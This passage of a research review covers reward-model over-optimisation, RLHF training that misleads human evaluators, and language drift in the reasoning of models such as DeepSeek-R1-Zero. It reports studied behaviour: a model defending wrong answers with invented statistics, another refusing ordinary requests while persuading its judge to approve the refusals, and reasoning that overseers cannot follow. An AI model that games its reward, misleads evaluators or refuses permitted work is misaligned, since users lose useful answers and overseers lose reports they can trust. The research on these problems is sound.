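The comparisons cover a limited range of answers, and reinforcement learning moves the language model out of that range. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better among those the annotators saw, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and the language model will keep adding words even after they stop helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit its comparisons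 well and still fail once it becomes the target of training.

Ordinary random error would do less harm. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero and the same variance. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast. Researchers call it over-optimisation when quality falls as the score rises. This can happen if the reward model makes a systematic mistake, as in the length example, or if its random errors are occasionally enormous.

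### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

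They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy as

d = √KL(π‖π_start)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed these curves:

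best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, and reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a score of β·exp(α/β − 1). (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

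The table uses illustrative rather than fitted values, with α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | **1.00** | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | **1.36** |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | −6.26 | 0.00 |

With these values, best-of-n gives the best answers when it chooses from about 147 candidates. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million candidates, and the chosen answers would be no better than the first one drawn.

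Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. Much of the divergence may have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

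One of their examples shows what over-optimised answers can look like. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose a description of a tornado. The proxy scored this answer 0.90, but the gold model scored it −0.34. With 30,000, the proxy chose a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold model clearly makes mistakes too.

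### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Training the proxies on more comparisons helped too, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but going through the same ones four times did not. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

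Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL, K, jointly limit the improvement. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Letting the language model move further helps only while K is below about log M, because beyond that the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. The logarithm also means that each additional comparison helps less than the one before. In the experiments, M rose from 600 to 300,000, but √log M rose only from 2.5 to 3.6.

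They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores, but for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the formula on a model that reinforcement learning had changed.

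Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before such training completes its first pass through the data.

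### Fluent answers that people misjudge

A gold model cannot show whether people become worse at judging the text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who had access to the story, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

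The second task, programming, did not use a learned reward. A program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own.

The table gives the evaluators' results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

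| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, although the proportion of correct answers barely changed. They were no less careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

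The arguments about the stories stayed fluent and became more coherent, whereas the Facebook negotiators' messages degenerated. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. As in the translation games, someone checking only for fluency would have missed the problem.

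The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. The method did little better than guessing, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code.

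### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously criticise these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models were not given the story at all. Neither network usually had enough information to identify the right option, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

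They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had hardly changed in the original study. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not explain all of the original result.

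Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have rewarded dense code, which is another explanation for the less readable programs.

Wen and colleagues defend the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

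The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward doesn't separate true answers from false ones, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers. That could become normal for tasks too hard for people to check. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often, which supports this reading.

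### What a KL penalty can and cannot fix

A KL penalty favours human usage when two outputs earn the same reward, but an answer that the reward model overrates earns a higher reward, which can outweigh the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy without measurably raising the gold score. It kept the language model from moving too far, but stopping training earlier would have had the same effect on quality. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

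Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and the failure can occur when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose that, because of such errors, the starting model's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy could produce those outputs with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average reward by about 10 or more.

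| Reward threshold t | Share of outputs above t under the new policy | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The new policy gets a much higher reward with almost no KL divergence from the original, yet nearly all its outputs are the same as before and the rest need not be good. The exact solution for a KL-penalised policy is also undefined here, because its normalising constant Z becomes infinite.

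Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. In practice, the errors are probably not independent of quality, since features such as length can affect both.

The researchers' tests found little sign of heavy tails. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores of one open reward model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore more a risk for future reward models than an explanation of the failures seen so far. Capping the reward would also prevent failures caused by heavy tails.

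### Ensembles and fresh labels

Researchers can score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 5 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher average, but optimising the minimum score favours the second. This discourages answers that only some of the models overrate.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this rule and a similar one that penalises disagreement removed all visible over-optimisation from best-of-n sampling. Simple averaging failed when 25% of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three scoring outputs needs less computation than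 three separate reward models and protects against over-optimisation about as well. Neither kind of ensemble can detect a mistake that all its members share, and models trained on the same judgements may well share some.

Fresh labels address the shift in outputs directly. Developers pause the training, ask people to compare the language model's current answers, and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is

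R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is β·d·ln k higher than without new labels. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the distance of 2.72 into two rounds raises the score from 1.36 to 2.30.

Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. New labels also don't correct the annotators' own errors. If people accept 70% of the wrong answers to a kind of question, asking them again will teach the new reward model to accept those answers too.

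### Aiming for the score of a human example

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target instead of restricting the language model. For each prompt x, they compared the reward model's score for the generated answer y with its score for a human demonstration y_demo, and trained the model to maximise

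−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_demo))²

An answer that scores far above the demonstration is penalised as much as one that scores equally far below it. The model has to match the demonstration's score, but not its wording.

They first trained a model to write positive film reviews. Maximising the reward alone produced nearly perfect scores, but another language model, acting as judge, rated the text's naturalness close to zero. A KL penalty of the right strength could prevent this. The best setting achieved 0.94 for success at the task and 0.73 for naturalness, on scales up to 1, but they had to try many settings to find it. The demonstration target needed no such search. It produced text about as natural as that from direct imitation and succeeded more often at the task.

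Summarisation was a weaker test because maximising the reward alone did little harm there. It did, however, reveal a limit of the method:

| Training | Reward score | Length in tokens | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Maximise the reward | 5.64 | 95 | 0.98 |
| Reward with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.96 |
| Match the demonstrations' reward | 4.17 | 138 | 0.97 |
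| Match their reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.96 |

A model trained to match the reward of the human demonstrations wrote summaries more than three times as long as the human ones, because that reward did not measure length usefully. The problem disappeared only when the researchers added length as a second target, so the method protects only the qualities that someone has thought to score.

It also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, about 22,000 in this experiment, which brings back much of the human data that reward models were meant to replace. It gives the model no incentive to do better than the demonstrations. A language model rated the quality of the text, so the ratings do not show that people would understand the text better or rate it more highly.

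### When a model does the judging

Human judgements are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in training. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges of up to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores.

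Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and every language model trained against one of these eventually over-optimised. Its judge gave it close to the maximum score while its gold score fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor a detailed marking scheme written by the gold judge prevented it.

One of the best-scoring models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded the judge to approve the refusal. The problem had seemed solved because the gold scores kept rising with the training scores, but the researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they checked. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test of creative writing, where the model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

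The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers did little to predict the results of training against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first had similar agreement scores with the gold judge, 87.8 and 89.3, but training against them had very different results. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, had more success by multiplying how often a language model already produces a flawed kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it. This method identified the first flaw to be exploited in all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred.

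Liu and colleagues' result also weakens the case for using a gold model as the final check, as Gao and colleagues did, because a rising gold score may mean only that the language model has learned to give answers that both the training judge and the gold model overrate. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had trouble because the wrong answers read well. In Liu and colleagues' study, anyone who read the refusals could see that they were useless, but the automatic scores gave no reason to read them.

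## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned without worked examples

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of a learned reward in mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check each answer against a known solution or a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards based on such checks to train a language model called R1-Zero, without showing it worked examples. The researchers did not use a reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit one during long training.

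### What DeepSeek left out and what it kept

Developers usually teach a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people often leave out steps such as checking their work.

R1-Zero had nevertheless learned from a vast amount of human text. Its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English web pages and e-books. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. Guo and colleagues think this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could then favour the good ones.

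R1-Zero was prompted to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. A correct answer earned one reward, and correct use of the markers earned another of equal weight. Neither reward depended on the content or language of the reasoning.

The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The training algorithm, called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared the reward r of each response with the rewards of the whole group:

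A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive value of A makes the tokens in the response more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Then A is about 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. As with the 2017 negotiating agents, every word in a successful response gets credit, including words that did not help.

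R1-Zero's training did include a KL penalty, but it was weak. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore applied only to changes since the last replacement, and over 10,400 steps the model could move far from the base model. Guo and colleagues chose this arrangement to leave the model room to explore.

### Better answers and messier reasoning

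On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in MATH, another collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The responses also grew much longer. Three experts listed words that suggest reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and these words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. (DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at about step 8,200, which made both length and accuracy jump.) In one trace, the model stops partway through an equation, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts again from the first step. People also check their work and start again,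 and the traces describe these strategies in common English words.

Guo and colleagues also report "poor readability" and say that R1-Zero occasionally mixed Chinese and English within a single trace. They suspect it did so because the base model had learned mainly from those two languages. The reward did not depend on whether R1-Zero kept to one language.

It is debatable whether mixing languages counts as language drift. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation. Someone who reads both Chinese and English might easily follow a trace that mixes the two, but an overseer who reads only one would miss part of it.

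### Two remedies and what they cost

DeepSeek then trained a more readable model, R1. The researchers started again from the base model and first trained it to imitate a few thousand readable examples drawn from R1-Zero's reasoning. To make these examples, they collected several traces for each problem, kept those that were readable and reached the right answer, and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another language model used the rewritten traces as a guide for rewriting more, translating them into the language of the question where necessary. People then checked the results.

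The second remedy was an extra reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace with 95 English words out of 100 would score 0.95 on an English question. DeepSeek added this score to the reward for a correct answer.

Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward to measure its effect. The reward kept the model's use of language consistent, whereas without it the model gradually mixed languages more. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. This is the clearest measurement of how much the reward reduces performance, but it comes from a much smaller model that had already learned from R1's data.

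The language reward checks only which language each word belongs to, so the translation agents that wrote "punk" when they meant "child" would have received the full reward. Even with this reward, Guo and colleagues found R1's output after the first round of reinforcement learning "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". They removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using the rest for further training.

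The loss in performance from the readable examples is harder to isolate. The table gives percentage scores for R1-Zero and three stages in R1's development.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
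| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The AIME scores of 77.9% and 59.0% come from separately trained models, so the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. R1-Zero, which scored 77.9%, had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model that scored 59.0% had only imitated a few thousand examples. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference on AIME, and the final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero.

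R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. Readability may be part of the reason, but R1 also had different training data, including about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, and a lower maximum response length in its first round of reinforcement learning. To measure how readability affected the scores, DeepSeek would have had to train two models that differed only in whether they were trained on the readable examples.

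Guo and colleagues wanted R1's traces to appeal to users, who tend to prefer first-person reasoning, so R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero does. They warn that this lively style mainly reflects their design choices and could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Unreadable passages and a faulty server

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported that some traces from R1 and other reasoning models contained passages of apparent nonsense, a more serious problem than mixed languages. Sullivan and Koller report that removing these passages considerably reduced the models' performance. They conclude that the text was useful to the models, and in that sense legible to them, even though people could not read it.

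Removing text is an imperfect test, because a trace with missing passages is unlike anything the model produced during training. The model might do worse because of the gaps, even if the missing words carried no information. Removing text also gives the model less computation before it answers, regardless of the text's content.

The source of the nonsense is also in doubt. Jose had used R1 through Targon, a company that runs open models on its own servers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment through another company, Novita, using the same code and collecting three responses to each of the same 100 science questions. GPT-4o again graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 2.3, compared with 4.3 in the original, and no trace scored above 5.

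R1 also answered more questions correctly when Novita ran it, 40.5% compared with 36.6% for Targon, and got fewer wrong, 28.8% compared with 40.3%. The rest were partly correct. The biggest differences were on the questions where the original traces had been least legible. On those questions, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. Targon had therefore probably set the model up incorrectly, which caused much of the nonsense.

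Jose found this argument convincing and replied that the paper does not properly support some of its claims. Jose also acknowledged that GPT-4o gave some legible traces poor scores for being hard to follow. Jose still thinks some other results may hold, including those suggesting that models make some use of illegible text. An illegible passage could help a model more than writing nothing, but less than clear reasoning would.

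The original study gave R1-Zero an average score of 4.59, hardly worse than R1's. Because R1's score is in doubt, this comparison is unreliable evidence that DeepSeek's remedies did little for legibility. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using a language model to detect it. So there is good evidence that R1-Zero's traces were untidy and sometimes mixed languages, but only weak evidence that outcome-only training taught either model to reason in nonsense.

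### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek still relied on people for the problems and their correct answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed these too by having one language model invent programming tasks and solve them.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check that the task is valid and the solution correct. The solver earns 1 for a correct solution. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the model's reward for inventing the task is

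1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right one time in four, and zero for a trivial or impossible task. This reward keeps the problems near the limit of what the model can do, much as self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in programming, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, though the two started from different models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained much less, with its overall average rising from 16.0% to 19.2%.

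The trained models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their code, as human programmers do. Zhao and colleagues also found that the Llama model occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought", which they call an "uh-oh moment". They were concerned about what the text said, so at least those traces were readable enough to reveal a possible problem. However, these are individual examples, and the main results are test scores, which don't measure whether the reasoning became harder to read. All the models had already learned from human text and code.

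### Three theorems about language drift

R1-Zero and Absolute Zero show what happened in particular training runs. Sullivan and Koller instead ask what outcome-only training allows in general. Write x for a question, z for a reasoning trace and y for an answer. P(z, y | x) is the probability that a person would produce that trace and answer, and π(z, y | x) is the model's probability. In symbols, their measure of language drift is

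LD(π) = average over x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

and the expected reward R(π) is the average probability that the model gives the correct answer.

They treat a training run as a series of saved models. In reinforcement learning, R(π) may never fall from one saved model to the next. In imitation, the model's average error in predicting the examples may never rise. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has some chance of appearing, however small. Under these assumptions, the three results introduced earlier take an exact form:

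- **Reinforcement learning sets no limit on drift.** From any starting model, and for any number you choose, some permitted run ends with more drift than that. In symbols, sup LD(π_n) = ∞, where π_n is the last model in a run and sup is the least upper limit over all permitted runs.
- **Imitation does set a limit.** For any starting model and any source of examples, there is a finite number γ such that LD(π_n) ≤ γ in every permitted run.
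- **Limiting drift limits reward.** For every limit ε ≥ 0, there is a looser limit δ > ε such that

max{R(π) : LD(π) ≤ δ} > max{R(π) : LD(π) ≤ ε}

The proof about reinforcement learning imagines an absurd model that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. Now mix it with the starting model π₀:

π_n = π₀/(n + 1) + n·π_absurd/(n + 1)

The reward never falls as n grows, because the absurd model is always right. But the probability of every other trace shrinks to 1/(n + 1) of its original value, which adds about ln(n + 1) to the drift. At n = 999, the model writes an ordinary trace about once in a thousand attempts, and the drift has grown by about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). The drift can grow without limit because ln(n + 1) does.

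### What the theorems leave open

The absurd model shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it is likely. A real training algorithm can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and the model would almost never produce the trace that people are least likely to write. The definition of a training run doesn't include this limit, because it requires only that the reward not fall. Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning does not cause drift by itself.

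The limit under imitation can also be very loose. In the proof, γ depends on how much more likely any text is to come from a person than from the source of the examples. For long texts, this ratio and γ can both be extremely large. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular imitation run may drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run on the same task.

Their theorem about reinforcement learning doesn't cover training with a KL penalty. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the reference policy π_ref stays fixed, the exact solution given earlier for the best policy π\* implies that

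LD(π\*) ≤ LD(π_ref) + 1/β

A fixed penalty therefore restores a limit, which rises as the penalty gets weaker. R1-Zero's penalty set no such overall limit, because its β was very small and its reference policy kept moving.

The theorem that limiting drift limits reward has the most worrying implication, because it seems to force developers to choose between performance and readable reasoning. But as mentioned earlier, their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the traces:

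drift = drift in the traces + drift in the answers, given the traces

Suppose people always write the same trace for a question, then give the right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. A model writes exactly the same trace but is more certain of the right answer. Its drift is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.01) ≈ 0.78

when it gives the right answer with probability 0.99. The table shows what happens as it becomes more certain still.

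| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Drift in the trace | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.78 nats |
| More certain model | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.46 nats |

The drift nearly doubles even though the wording of the trace stays the same. If the limit applied only to the traces, the theorem would no longer hold, because a model could write exactly what people write and still always answer correctly.

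Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They consider a task that people usually get wrong, where most human-like traces lead to a wrong answer. A model that kept writing such traces but gave the right answers would be pairing correct answers with incorrect reasoning. They argue that the words of the trace would no longer mean what they used to. This is a serious concern for oversight, because someone reading the trace would expect a different answer.

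But the model has another option, which is to write the correct solutions that people rarely find. Suppose people write a correct, clearly worded solution 1% of the time and a flawed one 99% of the time, while the model reverses these proportions. The drift in its traces is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.5 nats

This is a large drift, yet a person could have written every trace, and others could follow each one. The theorem therefore implies that a model that outperforms people must produce different output from theirs, but that output need not be harder to read.

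### A test on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller's experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The base models were Llama and Gemma, each with about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. The researchers trained each model five times by imitation and five times by reinforcement learning, for 30 runs in all. Both kinds of training used a prompt with two short worked examples.

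To measure legibility, they had three other small language models guess the answer from partial traces, a method adapted from earlier tests, including one by Roytburg and colleagues. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

In a second test, the readers were models of the same kind, trained by the same method in separate runs. This form of cross-play measures mutual legibility, meaning how well the models can read each other's output.

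The table compares reinforcement learning with imitation. A negative legibility figure means that reinforcement learning produced less legible traces. Each figure summarises the difference over all ten cut-off points as the area under a curve, so it is not a percentage of guesses.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Solved after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
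| Solved after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference in mutual legibility | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The comparison at similar accuracy uses versions of the models saved at different points in training. Matching accuracy matters because a weaker model makes more mistakes, and a reader may fail to predict a wrong answer even when the wording is clear. The differences for Llama and Gemma remained, so lower accuracy does not explain them.

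Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models were using their traces by replacing each trace with one of similar length from a different question. The probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for the Llama models trained by reinforcement learning, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen, so the words in the traces did affect the answers.

The mutual-legibility results suggest that separate runs drifted in different directions. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning had more trouble predicting one another's answers than the imitation models did. If this also happens in larger models, developers could not assume that a model would be good at monitoring another just because both were trained the same way. DORA's separate training runs in Diplomacy were similarly incompatible.

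### Did the drift come from unfamiliar tasks?

Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to a task being new to the model, based partly on how Qwen improved. Like the other base models, Qwen tended to carry on after its answer and invent another question, but the scoring rule counted only the last answer in a response. They estimate that about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, which did not require new ways of reasoning. Llama and Gemma had to discover methods that the base models did not reliably use, and drift in their wording may have been a side effect of that search.

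This explanation fits all three models, but they differ in many other ways, including the text they first learned from. A stronger test would be to train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks and compare its traces on the two kinds of task.

The imitation models learned from clear solutions that people had written, which may have made their traces more legible than before training. The reinforcement-learning traces could therefore score lower even if reinforcement learning had not made them less legible. Sullivan and Koller did not measure the legibility of traces from before training, so their results show a difference between the two methods but not how much either one changed legibility.

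The drift in their examples is mild. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", although the price was for the grooming, and then gave the correct answer of $70. In another, it had to subtract 2 from 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can easily work out the intended meaning in both cases. A Gemma model trained by imitation made a similar slip, writing "10 - 15 = 5", so such errors are not unique to reinforcement learning.

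Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that these examples are much easier to read than some traces from frontier models, which contain odd vocabulary and broken sentences. They also list as limitations that they used small models and a single dataset, and did not test ways to limit drift. They had no direct measure of human language, so they used the three reader models instead, although those models may have drifted too.

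R1-Zero fits Sullivan and Koller's explanation only loosely. Its base model could already solve some competition problems and had seen plenty of human reasoning, so reinforcement learning was likely to build mainly on familiar methods. Its readable self-corrections are consistent with this, but its mixing of languages may have come from bilingual training text rather than from the difficulty of the problems. Sullivan and Koller expect more drift as developers train models on problems that neither people nor earlier models can solve, because there are no human solutions to imitate and the base model is least likely to know a method already.

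## Frontier models of 2025 and 2026: how readable their reasoning is

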